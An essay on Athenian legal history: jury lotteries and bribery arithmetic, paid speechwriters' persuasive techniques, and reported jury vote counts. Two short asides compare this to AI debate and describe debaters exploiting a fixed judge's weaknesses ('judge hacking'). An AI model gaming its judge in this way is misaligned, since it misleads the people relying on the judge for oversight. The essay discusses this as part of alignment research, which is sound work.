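Modern writers often credit the lottery with stopping bribery without asking how many bribes it would have taken to sway a verdict. Greek Reporter's *The 2,500-Year-Old Machine That Helped Ancient Greeks Fight Corruption* says that bribery became much harder because nobody could predict who would serve. *Life, Death, and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* (American School of Classical Studies at Athens, 1994) goes further, saying that the lot, the size of the juries and the random assignment to courts made bribery impossible.

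In the earlier example, three courts of 500 are drawn from 2,500 volunteers. A rich defendant is due to appear in one of them. Suppose that 450 of his jurors are honest and would split 250 to 200 for conviction. If he has bribed the other 50, the vote is 250 to 250, and a tie acquits him.

If a briber knows the panel in advance, he needs 50 bribes. If the city draws the panel that morning, each volunteer has a one in five chance of sitting in his court, so he has to bribe about 250 men to get 50 of them onto his jury. Of the other 200, about half go home and half vote on other cases.

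Even 250 bribes would give a briber only about an even chance of getting the 50 jurors he needed in the right court, because the draw might put 44 of his men there, or 56. If the draw is treated as a simple lottery, he would have to bribe about 300 jurors for a 95% chance of getting 50.

Much of this protection came from the second lottery, which assigned jurors to particular courts. If the men selected by the dice could then have chosen their own court, 60% of the bribed men could have gone to the defendant's court, and about 83 bribes would have been enough.

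The defendant also has to guess how the honest jurors will vote. A stronger case against him raises the price quickly.

| How the unbribed jurors split, for and against conviction | Bribes needed if he knows the panel | Bribes needed before a draw from 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 50 | about 250 |
| 3 to 2 | 84 | about 420 |
| 2 to 1 | 125 | about 625 |

If a share *c* of the honest jurors favours conviction and *c* is more than half, the defendant must have bribed a fraction 1 − 1/(2*c*) of the panel to be acquitted. If the honest jurors favour conviction by 5 to 4, that fraction is one tenth. Because the panel is drawn by lot, he has to bribe one tenth of the volunteers to expect that share of the panel.

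The size of the panel does not change the number of bribes he needs on average. On a jury of 1,500 he would need 150 votes instead of 50, but each bribed man would be three times as likely to serve, so he would still have to bribe 250. The Old Oligarch's argument therefore works for a panel whose members are known beforehand, but with a lottery the average number of bribes depends on how many men turn up. If only 1,500 men had come for the 1,500 places, 150 bribes would have been enough.

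A larger panel still makes it less likely that a briber wins by luck. Suppose the defendant bribes only 200 of the 2,500 volunteers, which on average is too few to get him the votes he needs. He would have about a one in six chance of getting them on a panel of 200, and about one in 25 on a panel of 500.

It is less clear how much the lottery raised the price of bribing a jury. Nobody recorded what a juror's vote cost. If each bribe was ten days' jury pay, or five drachmas, 250 bribes would have cost 1,250 drachmas. A man with four talents (24,000 drachmas), roughly the level at which it became very hard to avoid paying for festivals or warships, could have raised that sum if his life was at stake. He could also have promised to pay only the men who ended up on his jury, and only if he was acquitted. This would have cut the number of payments back to 50, and it would have mattered less that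 he could not see how anyone voted.

A briber would still have had to approach 250 people. If each had a 1% chance of refusing and reporting him (an invented figure), his chance of going unreported would be about 61% with 50 men and 8% with 250. The lottery's main effect may have been to make a bribery plot too large to hide.

AI debaters have nobody to bribe, but a debater that has trained against one fixed judge resembles a litigant who knows in advance who his jurors will be. It has had time to learn that judge's weaknesses and can exploit them (judge hacking). Drawing the judge from a large pool would help if its members made different mistakes. It would do little against an argument that fools nearly all of them, since a speaker can mislead 500 people as easily as 50.

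### Ways around the lottery

A defendant who could not afford to bribe 250 jurors could try bribing witnesses instead. A case might depend on only two or three, and the litigants knew their names well before the trial. Apollodorus accuses Stephanus of lying under oath and of stealing statements that supported the truth. Demosthenes complains in *Against Meidias* that the rich have witnesses and supporting speakers ready to use, while some of his own witnesses do not even want to tell the truth. Neither man was impartial, and neither complaint proves bribery, but litigants clearly had the opportunity to bribe witnesses, especially once witnesses no longer faced cross-examination.

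Paying the prosecutor was cheaper still. The same speech contains a statement by Dionysius and Antiphilus, who were prosecuting a man named Aristarchus for killing their relative. They testify that Meidias offered them small sums to let Aristarchus go and put Demosthenes' name in the indictment instead. If this is true, Meidias tried to protect Aristarchus and ruin Demosthenes without approaching any jurors. The statement is another document that a later editor might have inserted.

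The jury lottery could not help litigants whose cases never reached a jury. Aeschines tells of a man called Pittalakos who sued two politicians for beating him up. The arbitrator, a friend and former lover of one of the politicians, kept putting off his decision as a favour, and Pittalakos eventually gave up. Aeschines was attacking both politicians when he told the story, so the details are doubtful.

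Political clubs were another way to apply pressure. Thucydides mentions sworn clubs in Athens in 411 BC whose members supported one another in lawsuits and elections, and Aristotle associates the clubs of 404 with the upper-class supporters of oligarchy. The law that Apollodorus quotes deals with both cliques and jury bribery, but its clause on cliques covers only those that aimed to overthrow the democracy, so wealthy friends who came to support a defendant were presumably not breaking it.

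The lottery also failed to keep partisans away from the jurors. Demosthenes opens *On the False Embassy*, his speech prosecuting Aeschines in 343 BC, by reminding the jury how people had pestered them while the lots were being drawn. Partisans could easily find potential jurors in the crowd waiting for the draw, even if nobody yet knew who would be chosen. Some litigants also tried magic, and some of their surviving curse tablets target possible jurors.

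### Why there are so few scandals

The sources describe only a few cases of jury bribery. Even at the low estimate of 150 days a year, the courts sat on about 13,000 days between Anytus' trial and the end of the democracy in 322 BC. Only about a hundred court speeches survive, most of them about other matters, so a bribery trial could easily have left no trace.

Detection was also weak. Athens relied on private citizens to prosecute bribery (Conover 2012). A volunteer prosecutor had to find his own evidence, and he risked a heavy fine if he lost badly. The law punished both giving and taking bribes, so both parties had good reason to keep quiet. The secret ballot also hid which votes had been bought.

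The surviving record would therefore look much the same whether the lottery prevented bribery or the bribery was well hidden. The accusations that survive are hard to use as evidence either way, because Athenian politicians accused each other of taking bribes so freely that a charge may reflect only enmity.

The calculation about the volunteers is better evidence than the small number of scandals. It shows that buying a verdict outright would have been difficult after the change to a daily draw, at least when many more men turned up than the courts needed. It does not support the American School's stronger claim that bribery was impossible. Athenian juries sentenced men to death for bribery in the 340s, when the daily draw was already in use. Those men may have been innocent, or they may have exploited a gap that the precautions of around 340 then closed.

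## Speeches written for pay: what the surviving texts show

An Athenian could legally pay a professional to write his court speech, though he could be put to death for bribing a juror. In the 350s BC the teacher Isocrates remarked that a great many men wrote speeches for litigants.

### The speechwriters and their clients

Antiphon, who worked in the later fifth century, may have been the first of these speechwriters. *Lives of the Ten Orators*, a late collection of biographies attributed to Plutarch but probably not by him, reports that "some say" he was, and its compiler knew of no court speech by anyone earlier. The comic poet Platon mocked Antiphon's love of money. In 411 BC Antiphon helped to lead a short-lived oligarchic coup, and at his trial for treason his accusers brought up the money he made from writing speeches. He answered that he had no motive, since an oligarchy would have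 had no use for a speechwriter, while his skill with words made him powerful under the democracy. The court sentenced him to death.

Lysias belonged to a wealthy Syracusan family and lived in Athens as a resident foreigner. The oligarchs of 404 BC killed his brother and took his property, and he spent much of the next twenty years writing for private clients. Dinarchus, the youngest of the well-known speechwriters, was not a citizen either, and his translator Burtt explains that this kept him out of public life. He could still write for men who took part in it, and one of his surviving speeches accuses Demosthenes of taking stolen money. Ellopos' *History of Ancient Greece* reports that all eleven of Isaeus' surviving speeches concern inheritances, so he seems to have specialized in them. Demosthenes and Hyperides were leading politicians who wrote for clients and also spoke in cases of their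 own.

No contract between a speechwriter and a client survives, so historians have to infer how commissions worked from jokes and the speeches themselves. The client told his story and named his witnesses. The writer chose what to include, presumably helped to find useful laws, and drafted a text for the client to memorize. The client had to sound as if he were improvising. Some writers offered other services too, such as Ctesicles, who arranged a settlement.

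The speechwriter probably had more say than the client in what went into the speech. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, sketched a grumbler who wins his case by a unanimous vote and then complains that his speechwriter left out many of his best arguments. Worthington (1993), in *Once More, The Client/Logographos Relationship*, takes the joke as a sign of the writer's control.

In Plutarch's essay *On Talkativeness*, a man tells Lysias that his new speech seemed wonderful on the first reading but feeble on the second and third. Lysias asks whether the jurors will hear it more than once. The story is late and possibly invented, but it fits how the courts worked, since jurors had no text to reread and no time to discuss the case before they voted.

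### The ban on paid supporting speakers

The bribery law that Apollodorus quoted also banned pay for supporting speakers, but it did not apply to speechwriters, because they stayed out of the courtroom. No source records whether the Athenians left this gap on purpose. A wider ban would have been hard to enforce, because the client delivered the speech as his own and a prosecutor could hardly have told a paid speech from one that a relative had helped write for free.

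The speechwriting trade depended on litigants speaking for themselves, which may have been a custom rather than a law. Victor Bers, in *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers*, finds only one piece of evidence for a legal requirement, a remark by the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, who wrote centuries later.

Litigants often had friends argue part of their case. In *Litigation and Cooperation*, Rubinstein attributes 31 of 93 surviving speeches to these supporting speakers. She finds signs of them in 28 of 36 public trials and 21 of 47 private suits. They were probably rarer in private suits because a supporter's speech used up the litigant's time on the water clock, which stopped for witness statements.

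A supporter could legally deliver a speech written by a professional, as long as the money went to the writer. When the banker Phormio went to court in about 350 BC, a friend spoke for him from a text by Demosthenes. Christ, in a 2002 review of Rubinstein's book, adds that a rich prosecutor could recruit an ordinary citizen to his team and give him a purchased speech to deliver.

Rubinstein also describes tricks that the ban did little to prevent. A rich man could pay someone else to be the named prosecutor in a public suit, then appear as that man's supporter and so avoid the fine for a bad defeat. A defendant could pay a member of the prosecution team to drop out, since only the named prosecutor faced a penalty for withdrawing. There is less evidence for a third trick, in which a supporter took money to speak badly on purpose.

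### Euphiletus and his wife's lover

Lysias wrote *On the Murder of Eratosthenes* for Euphiletus, a householder who had killed his wife's lover and argued that the law allowed it. Such pleas went to one of the old homicide courts, so an ordinary jury probably did not hear the speech. But nearly every modern discussion of speechwriting uses it because the speaker seems so artless.

Euphiletus begins by describing his house, which had two floors. After the baby was born, he moved upstairs so that his wife would not have to risk the stairs at night when she washed the baby. One night the baby cried and he told her to go down and feed it. She locked him in, as if for a joke. He heard the doors bang, and in the morning she told him the lamp had gone out and she had fetched a light from the neighbours. He thought she had powder on her face, although her brother had been dead for less than a month,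 but he said nothing.

These details, such as his noticing the powder and letting it pass, make him look slow and trusting, which was useful to a man accused of luring his victim into a trap. Diotima, a website that hosts a translation, describes him as honest, hard-working and perhaps a little gullible, the kind of man an ordinary jury would like. Critics in antiquity admired Lysias for *ethopoeia*, or "character making", though *Persuasive Ethopoeia in Dionysius's Lysias* notes that modern scholars disagree about what the ancient critics meant by the term.

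Other facts in the speech fit his innocence less well. When the maid told him that Eratosthenes was in the house, Euphiletus slipped out, called on one friend after another and stopped at a shop for torches before going into the bedroom. He may have wanted witnesses, or he may have been carrying out a plan. The speech could even be fiction that Lysias circulated to entertain readers, in which case it shows his skill at portraying a character but isn't evidence about a real trial.

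Euphiletus's legal argument is weaker. Under the homicide statute, a man who caught an adulterer in the act could kill him without punishment. He could also take money instead, and by then most husbands did. Euphiletus presents this permission as a command. He tells the court that the law ordered him to kill, and claims to have told Eratosthenes that the city's law was killing him. The clerk read the statute aloud, so an attentive listener could have noticed the difference, but it was nobody's job to point it out.

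Euphiletus then argues that Athenian law treated seduction as worse than rape, because a rapist owed double damages whereas a husband could kill a seducer. He infers that the lawgiver must have thought persuasion did more harm than force because it corrupted the wife's mind as well. Historians long accepted this as a statement of Athenian values. Harris, in *Did the Athenians Regard Seduction as a Worse Crime than Rape?* (1990), calls it one of the most ingenious arguments in Athenian oratory but does not believe it. He thinks Euphiletus described the statutes to suit his case.

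Euphiletus' comparison is certainly selective. He sets the harshest consequence a seducer could face beside one of the milder ones for a rapist. A rapist might also have faced a public suit for *hubris*, a grave insult to a person's honour, which had no upper limit on the penalty. Brown, in *Athenian Attitudes to Rape and Seduction*, agrees with Harris. Carey, in *Rape and Adultery in Athenian Law*, grants that Harris has undermined several common assumptions but still thinks the traditional view is broadly right. Specialists with years to study the texts cannot agree on whether Euphiletus misled the court, so the jurors had little chance of working it out before they voted.

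### Ariston's beating

Ariston, the young man who delivered Demosthenes' *Against Conon*, told the court that a group of drunken men had knocked him down, beaten him and stolen his cloak as he walked through the Agora one evening. He said that one of them, Conon, had stood over him crowing and flapping his arms like a winning fighting cock.

Ariston starts with garrison duty on the frontier two years before the beating, where Conon's sons drank from midday onwards, beat the slaves in his party and emptied chamber pots over them. When he and his messmates complained to the general, the sons attacked them too. The jurors hear all this before Ariston reaches the evening in the Agora. But Conon does not seem to have been at the camp, so the story is evidence about his sons and has little bearing on the main point in dispute, which was whether Conon himself had hit Ariston.

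Ariston also predicts Conon's defence to the jurors. He says Conon will laugh the matter off as young men brawling over girls and will produce drinking companions to swear that he never touched anyone. Ariston describes these witnesses as men who put on a stern Spartan look by day and misbehave at night. The jurors would therefore have this description in mind when they heard Conon's witnesses. Conon's speech does not survive, so nobody knows whether he planned to say any of this.

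Ariston had brought a private suit for assault, but Bers and Lanni observe that he quotes the laws on stealing clothes and on *hubris* and never the law on assault. A form of the word *hubris* is his first word and nearly his last. He says he would gladly have prosecuted Conon on a capital charge, but his friends advised him not to attempt anything so ambitious at his age. This explanation made him seem modest and let him draw on the outrage of the graver charge while running only the lower risk of a private suit.

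It is hard to call this deceptive if the beating happened as he described it. A doctor gave evidence about his injuries, and a man who has really been beaten and humiliated has good reason to want the jurors to feel it. The garrison story could also have helped them judge which side was more likely to have started the fight. But a false accuser could have hired Demosthenes to write much the same speech.

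### Neaira's past

In the late 340s Apollodorus, the banker's son, took part in a prosecution that relied even more on reputation. The prosecution speech, *Theomnestus and Apollodorus Against Neaera*, survives among the works of Demosthenes, but Apollodorus wrote most or all of it. He wrote his own speeches, and Choustoulaki (2024) reports that scholars now generally accept him as the author of at least seven in the Demosthenic collection.

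The charge was that Neaira, a foreigner, was living as the wife of an Athenian called Stephanus (a different man from the witness in *Against Stephanus*). If the jury convicted her, the city would sell her into slavery. Apollodorus' son-in-law Theomnestus opens the case and says he wants revenge because Stephanus had tried to ruin the family in court. He then hands over to Apollodorus as his supporting speaker.

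Editors divide the text into 126 short sections. About thirty tell Neaira's life story, from her purchase as a child by a brothel-keeper in Corinth to her arrival in Stephanus' house. The speechwriter Lysias appears in the story as the lover of another of the brothel-keeper's girls, and he paid for her to visit Athens for a religious festival. Nearly forty more concern Phano, whom Apollodorus calls Neaira's daughter, and her two failed marriages to Athenians. One of her husbands held an office that required his wife to perform secret rites for the city, so Apollodorus could also accuse the family of offending the gods.

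Neaira's past was relevant up to a point, since Apollodorus had to show that she was not Athenian, and he did so at length and with witnesses. He also had to show that she lived with Stephanus as his wife and not as his mistress, because an Athenian man could legally keep a mistress. He had much less evidence for this. Stephanus apparently intended to say that his children came from an earlier marriage to a citizen woman. Apollodorus answered mainly that Stephanus had refused to hand over Neaira's slaves for questioning under torture.

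No professional wrote Apollodorus's speech against Neaira for him. Near the end, he asks the jurors what they will say to their wives and daughters at home if they acquit such a woman. Neaira was in court but could not speak for herself. Among the famous speeches, this one is the clearest case of a speaker using the jurors' prejudices to make up for a gap in his proof.

### Claims of inexperience

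Speakers often told jurors that they had no practice in speaking. Bers points out that Lysias, a leading professional, wrote one such claim for a client in a property dispute. The client says he is so unskilled that he may fail to say what he needs to, even about his own affairs.

The claim of inexperience lowered expectations, explained any stumbles, and helped to show that the speaker was not a sycophant, the Athenian term for a man who brought lawsuits for profit. Speakers usually paired it with a warning that the opponent was dangerously clever. One of Isaeus' clients complains that his opponents are able and well-prepared speakers, whereas he has never spoken in court, even on his own behalf. Hyperides took the warning further in a speech he wrote for a man who had bought a perfume business loaded with debts. The buyer abuses the seller, Athenogenes, for being a speechwriter.

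Aeschines gave the most elaborate version of this warning at the trial of Timarchus. He asked the jurors to imagine Demosthenes at home afterwards, boasting to his pupils that he had stolen the case by distracting the jury from the charge with talk of foreign affairs. The trick was common and the advice was fair, but Aeschines was himself a trained speaker asking the jurors to convict without eyewitnesses.

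Jurors cannot use a claim to tell honest beginners from coached clients if both make it. The warning about clever opponents has the same weakness. Jurors could watch how a man behaved, and a nervous farmer may have shown that he was reciting a memorized text. The best speechwriters seem to have allowed for that by giving such a client plain sentences.

### The quarrel over Pasion's bank

Pasion, a former slave who became the richest banker in Athens, died in about 370 BC. Phormio, his own former slave and manager, produced a will of Pasion's that gave him the widow in marriage. Some twenty years later, Pasion's elder son Apollodorus sued Phormio for a huge sum that he said belonged to the bank. Phormio replied with a plea that the suit was inadmissible, which allowed his side to speak first. Demosthenes wrote the speech, now numbered 36. It presents Phormio as a loyal manager who had enriched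 the family and Apollodorus as a spendthrift. The speech impressed the jurors so much that they refused to listen to Apollodorus.

Apollodorus then sued Stephanus, one of Phormio's witnesses, for false testimony. In speech 45, the first *Against Stephanus*, he portrays Phormio as an ungrateful foreigner who stole his old master's money and perhaps seduced the master's wife. If Demosthenes also wrote this speech, he wrote for both sides of the quarrel within a year or two. Plutarch repeats the story that he did in *Life of Demosthenes* 15, and compares him to a man who sells two enemies knives from the same shop.

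Plutarch lived more than four centuries after the trials. In the same passage, he attributes to Demosthenes a speech that Apollodorus used against the general Timotheus, but modern scholars do not think Demosthenes wrote it. So Plutarch is not a reliable guide to Apollodorus' speeches.

The earliest evidence comes from Aeschines, an enemy of Demosthenes but one who spoke within a few years of the trials. According to *Demosthenes, or Pseudo-Demosthenes, xlv (In Stephanum i)* (Pearson, 1969), Aeschines accused Demosthenes of showing Apollodorus the speech for Phormio before the trial, which would have been a serious betrayal of a client. Aeschines wanted to prove that Demosthenes could not be trusted, but he did not accuse him of writing for both sides. Either he did not know, or it had not happened, or Athenians did not think it particularly shameful.

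The main argument for the story is style. Pearson finds speech 45 different from the other speeches Apollodorus delivered, which are amateurish and so alike, in Pearson's view, that one man must have written them all. In 1895 Hüttner compared speech 45 with Demosthenes' undisputed work and collected a large body of evidence that Demosthenes wrote it, but he ended by warning readers not to trust his arguments too much. Many modern scholars add that Demosthenes was doing a favour for a political ally who shared his views on public spending, though no ancient writer mentions this motive.

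Demosthenes probably wrote both speeches. The stylistic evidence is reasonably good and nobody has proposed a more likely author, but the charge that he leaked Phormio's speech rests only on an enemy's word. The two speeches also come from separate trials with different defendants, so it is somewhat unfair to say that he wrote for both sides of the same case.

Speech 45 shows how much a good writer could do for a client with a bad record. Stephanus had sworn that Apollodorus refused to open a copy of his father's will at the arbitration. Pearson notices that Apollodorus tells this story without explaining what was in the will. Apollodorus later argues that a document releasing Phormio from all claims is a forgery, and that even if the jurors think it is genuine, it proves that Stephanus lied.

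Apollodorus' own second speech against Stephanus is cruder. Pearson remarks that Apollodorus had laws read out at every opportunity, sometimes with little regard for their relevance. One, a law of Solon, barred men adopted into another family from leaving that family's property by will. Apollodorus argued that the Athenian people had "adopted" his father, Pasion, when they made him a citizen, and that Pasion therefore could not make a will. The Greek verb can have both senses, but the law was about family property, not naturalized citizens.

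He also relied on a clause that allowed men without legitimate sons to make a will. But Athenians with sons also made wills, as Demosthenes' father had. A juror who knew of such wills might have recognized that the argument was misleading, while other jurors would have had to rely on Stephanus to explain the problem.

### The speeches that did not survive

Modern readers know these methods from about 150 surviving speeches by the ten approved orators, most of them written for court. Bers, in *The Challenge of Court Speech*, counts at most nineteen for the Assembly. Many more speeches are lost. *Lives of the Ten Orators* reports 425 under Lysias' name, of which ancient critics accepted 233 as genuine. A little over thirty survive, so modern readers have at most about one in seven of the genuine ones.

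Which speeches survived depended on both their success and their style. A speechwriter had reason to circulate his best work as an advertisement, booksellers copied what people would buy, and later scholars and teachers kept the speeches they admired as prose. The *Lives* reports that Lysias lost only two cases. The figure sounds like legend, but it could also reflect a habit of not publishing defeats.

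Scholars disagree about how closely the texts match what the jurors heard. Kenneth Dover argued in 1968 that client and writer sometimes composed a speech together, and that the client could add to it before publishing it. Worthington thinks the writer revised and circulated it, because most clients weren't literate enough to produce a polished final version. Others doubt that anyone changed much, because a winning speech needed no improvement and rewriting a losing one would hardly have fooled future clients, who could ask about the result. That argument is more convincing for the main line of a case than for its wording. A writer could easily have added a reply to something the opponent said at the trial, making it look as if he had predicted the defence.

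For most trials, only one side's speech survives, without the result. A reader of *Against Conon* is in a worse position than the jurors, who also heard Conon. Many of the laws and witness statements are also missing, or may be later editors' additions. When a claim in one of these speeches looks like a trick, the missing evidence may have proved it true.

The largest gap in the surviving texts is speeches by men who had no professional help. Christ thinks the richest 5 to 10% of citizens were far more active in the courts than everyone else, since they had more property to dispute and more political enemies. Bers accepts that the rich were prominent but argues that poorer men also appeared often. Officials settled claims of up to ten drachmas themselves, which leaves plenty of small disputes above that limit, and the courts sat too often to have heard only major cases. In Aristophanes' *Wasps*,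 a bread-seller threatens to sue an old juror for knocking over her loaves, and Bers thinks such jokes needed an audience used to seeing ordinary people go to court. If he is right, many jurors spent much of their time listening to speeches quite unlike the ones that survive.

### Whether the speechwriters exploited the jurors

A speechwriter exploits jurors if he relies on a mistake they are likely to make, and that mistake moves them towards a verdict they would have rejected had they understood the case. Proving this for a particular trial would require the facts, the opponent's reply and some idea of why the jurors voted as they did, but we don't have all three for any surviving trial.

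The speeches show what professional speechwriters expected to work. This is some evidence of what did work, because the writers' income depended on their reputation with clients. It is weaker evidence than a verdict, because lawyers in any age keep up habits that don't affect the outcome.

Speechwriters could also help jurors reach the right answer. Phormio had been born a foreigner and, according to his friends, was a helpless speaker. He seems to have had a good case, but without Demosthenes' speech the jury might never have followed it. A written speech put events in order, named the witnesses and left out much of an anxious man's rambling. The opponent could hire his own writer, and if both did, the jurors heard each case at close to its best.

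The jurors were experienced too. Hansen estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 of them sat on an average court day and that the courts met on 175 to 225 days a year. If that work was shared evenly among the 6,000 sworn jurors, each would have served 44 to 75 days a year. A man who served for several years would have heard hundreds of litigants claim to be inexperienced. He could also shout at a speaker who misstated a law he knew.

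This defence is strongest when both litigants could afford similar help, which they often could not. No reliable figure for a speechwriter's fee survives, but Bers thinks it close to certain, a point he repeats in *Terrors of the Courtroom*, that the better writers charged far more than a poor man could or would pay. In an anecdote in the *Lives*, Isocrates charges 1,000 drachmas for a course in rhetoric, well over a year's wages for a skilled workman, and refuses to sell the young Demosthenes a fifth of it for 200. The story is doubtful and is about lessons rather than a speech, but it shows what people believed the best training cost.

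One possible exception is a surviving speech Lysias wrote for a disabled man defending a state allowance of one obol a day, a third of a juror's pay. Some scholars do not believe such a man could have hired Lysias, and treat the speech as an exercise. Lysias may instead have lowered or waived his fee for someone he knew.

Litigants' help ranged widely, from a speech by a famous professional to nothing at all. Bers imagines some litigants buying a complete speech with coaching, others affording only an outline and a few finished paragraphs, and others relying on what they had picked up by watching trials. So even when both sides had paid for help, one might have had Demosthenes and the other a poor speechwriter. The jurors could not accurately correct for the difference, because neither man would admit where his speech came from.

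Long experience also gave jurors little chance to learn which signs of honesty were reliable. They learned which phrases litigants liked to use, but after a trial they rarely found out who had told the truth. Speechwriters, however, soon found out whether a speech had won, so they could learn what persuaded jurors. When jurors grew suspicious of polished speaking, a writer as good as Lysias could make a client sound plain by having him talk about everyday things such as his stairs and his baby.

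AI debate can remove one of these inequalities, because developers can pit two copies of the same model against each other, with equal skill and at equal cost. But debaters trained on a judge's verdicts also learn from every win and loss. On questions with no checkable answer, the judge, like an Athenian juror, never finds out which votes were mistakes.

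## Verdicts and vote counts: did the juries judge well?

Historians rarely know how an Athenian trial ended. Bers and Lanni list this among the main weaknesses of the court speeches as evidence. Vote counts are even rarer, with only about a dozen surviving from the many thousands of cases the courts heard.

### Where the figures come from

Everyone in court heard the crier announce the totals. Rhodes (1981), in *Notes on Voting in Athens*, points out that the courts needed an exact count to tell whether a prosecutor had won a fifth of the votes. In the Assembly, officials usually estimated a show of hands.

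The Athenians hardly ever carved a jury's totals on stone. Todd, in *The Publication of Voting-Figures in the Ancient Greek World*, finds only one certain example, in the accounts of Apollo's sanctuary on Delos for 351/0 BC, where a jury in Athens is recorded as acquitting a man from the island of Ios by 399 votes to 100. Todd suggests that the Athenians normally kept such figures off public monuments because a narrow loser might have used them to reopen the dispute. Publishing a large majority carried less risk. After winning a boundary dispute in the second century BC, the people of Messene put up an inscription announcing their win by 140 votes to 7.

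Most of the other figures come from speakers who mentioned earlier trials to help win their current case. They favored tiny majorities, which made better stories. Lanni's *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (2026) cites a catalogue of these close votes, Filonik's *Acquitted / Convicted by a Single Vote?* (2025), and repeats Filonik's warning that speakers may not have reported the counts reliably.

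| Defendant | Reported vote | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, 399 BC | Conviction; thirty votes short of acquittal | Plato, who was in court |
| Aristophon, about 362 | Acquittal by two votes | Hyperides, who had prosecuted him |
| Kephisodotos, about 359 | Conviction; three votes short of a death sentence | Demosthenes, in a later case |
| Man from Ios, 351/0 | Acquittal by 399 to 100 | Inscription |
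| Euaion, before 346 | Conviction by one vote | Demosthenes, in a later case |
| Aeschines, 343 | Acquittal by thirty votes | Biographies written centuries later |
| Leocrates, about 331 | Tie | Aeschines, soon afterwards |
| Ctesiphon, 330 | Acquittal; prosecutor won less than a fifth | Biographies written centuries later |

The general Kephisodotos escaped a death sentence by three votes, according to Demosthenes. In the same speech, Demosthenes gives the same margin for Kimon, a general who had been dead for about a century, so "three votes" looks a little like a figure of speech.

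Euaion had killed a man who hit him at a dinner party. Demosthenes cited the case in *Against Meidias* because Meidias had punched him in public and he wanted credit for not hitting back. It helped his argument that almost half of Euaion's jurors had apparently excused even a killing after such an insult. He also told his audience why each side had voted as it did, which he could not have known because the ballot was secret.

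### The trial of Socrates

In 399 BC Meletus, Anytus and Lycon prosecuted the philosopher Socrates for failing to recognize the city's gods, introducing new ones and corrupting the young. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of the defence, Socrates says after the verdict that he would have been acquitted if thirty votes had gone the other way. Plato was a devoted follower of Socrates, but he had attended the trial and was writing for readers who could remember it.

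Plato's figure of thirty votes fits a jury of 500 that split 280 to 220. Moving thirty votes would have made it 250 each, and a tie acquitted the defendant. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote a life of Socrates some six centuries later, mentions 281 votes, which modern scholars usually interpret as 281 to 220 on a jury of 501. In that case, moving thirty votes would still have left a majority of one against Socrates, so Plato must have been rounding.

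Plato then has Socrates joke about the count. There were three prosecutors, so Socrates gives each of them a third of the 280 votes, or about 93. Meletus would have needed 100 to escape a fine, so Socrates claims to have beaten him. Todd warns that ancient writers sometimes played with voting figures, and this passage is a good example.

Diogenes adds that eighty more jurors voted for the death penalty than had voted for conviction. If he is right, at least eighty men sentenced Socrates to death after voting to acquit him. They may have been annoyed by how he responded when asked to propose a penalty. In Plato's version, Socrates first suggests he deserves free meals at public expense, then offers a fine of 3,000 drachmas guaranteed by his friends. Xenophon, another follower, writes that Socrates refused to propose any penalty.

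Diogenes also repeats a story, which may be invented, that Lysias wrote a defence speech for Socrates, who said it was fine but did not suit him. The story appeals to anyone who blames the verdict on poor presentation, because a speech by Lysias might well have won over the thirty more jurors Socrates needed for acquittal.

Bers and Lanni call the trial of Socrates an outrage and the best-known example of Athenian justice. It is harder to say exactly what the jurors got wrong, because the prosecutors' speeches are lost and Plato and Xenophon both wrote to defend Socrates. Aeschines told a jury in 346/5 BC that the Athenians had executed Socrates for teaching Critias, a leader of the oligarchs of 404. If this was the real reason, the jurors punished him for something outside the charge. But a juror could also have honestly believed that Socrates was impious, as most Athenians understood the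 word. In that case the verdict followed the law, and modern readers who condemn it are often objecting to the law as well.

The size of the majority suggests that a different jury would probably have convicted Socrates too. If juries were random samples of the available jurors, and those jurors were evenly divided about him, fewer than one in 200 juries of 500 would have cast 280 or more votes against him. This is evidence that the verdict was consistent, but it does not show that it was correct, because jurors who share a prejudice will also agree.

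With a margin of one, two or three votes, a different draw of jurors could easily have reversed the result. If the reports are accurate, Euaion's legal guilt depended partly on who heard his case.

### The tied vote on Leocrates

Leocrates left Athens for Rhodes after Macedon defeated the Athenians at Chaeronea in 338 BC. He came back years later, and the politician Lycurgus prosecuted him for treason. Soon after the trial, Aeschines told another jury that the votes had been equal, and that one more against Leocrates would have meant banishment or death.

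Historians have usually concluded that the tied vote acquitted Leocrates, since Aristotle states that a tie favoured the defendant. Sullivan proposed in 2002 that the jury convicted him and then tied over the penalty, so he received the milder one. On that reading, Lycurgus's prosecution, famous as a defeat, partly succeeded.

The argument depends on whether the words "or put to death" belong in Aeschines' sentence. The nineteenth-century editor Schaefer deleted them because he thought the previous verb already referred to throwing an executed man's body over the border, and Sullivan used the shortened text. Bianchi, in *Ancora su Eschine, III 252*, studied the seven known uses of the verb from the classical period and found that it normally meant "banish", so the deleted words are not redundant. With them restored, Aeschines' phrase loosely describes the danger Leocrates had faced instead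 of precisely recording a proposed penalty. Bianchi's objection weakens Sullivan's case, and acquittal remains the more natural reading.

Nobody disputes that Leocrates left the city. The jurors disagreed about whether leaving amounted to treason, and Lycurgus admitted in his speech that earlier lawgivers had not foreseen such an act. He asked the jurors to be lawgivers as well as judges, and about half of them seem to have done so.

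### Demosthenes against Aeschines, twice

Demosthenes and Aeschines, two of the best speakers in Athens, met in court in 343 and again in 330 BC. Both men's speeches survive from both trials, which is very unusual.

In 343 BC Demosthenes accused Aeschines of taking bribes and betraying the city while on an embassy to Philip, the king of Macedon. The *Lives of the Ten Orators* reports that Aeschines was acquitted by thirty votes. Plutarch attributes the same figure to Idomeneus, a writer of about 300 BC, but wonders whether the case ever came to trial, since neither Demosthenes nor Aeschines clearly mentions it later. A margin of thirty is impossible if 501 men voted, because an odd number of votes cannot produce an even margin. The figure may be rounded, or it may mean that thirty jurors would have had to change sides to convict him.

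The trial of 330 concerned an honour for Demosthenes. As a commissioner for repairing the city walls, he had added 10,000 drachmas of his own money to the public funds. In 336 Ctesiphon proposed that the city give Demosthenes a gold crown and announce it in the theatre, on the grounds that he always spoke and acted in the people's best interests. Aeschines blocked the proposal by charging Ctesiphon with breaking the law, and the case came to trial six years later. Demosthenes defended Ctesiphon with the speech now called *On the Crown*.

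Aeschines' legal argument sounded strong. The law prohibited crowning an official before he had passed the audit at the end of his term, and Demosthenes had not yet passed his when Ctesiphon proposed the crown. Demosthenes answered that the crown was for his gift, which needed no audit, and cited earlier decrees honouring other men in the same way. *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases against Illegal Decrees* (Harris 2019) argues that surviving inscriptions support Demosthenes' interpretation and contradict Aeschines'. A juror who knew about those awards had a sound legal reason to acquit.

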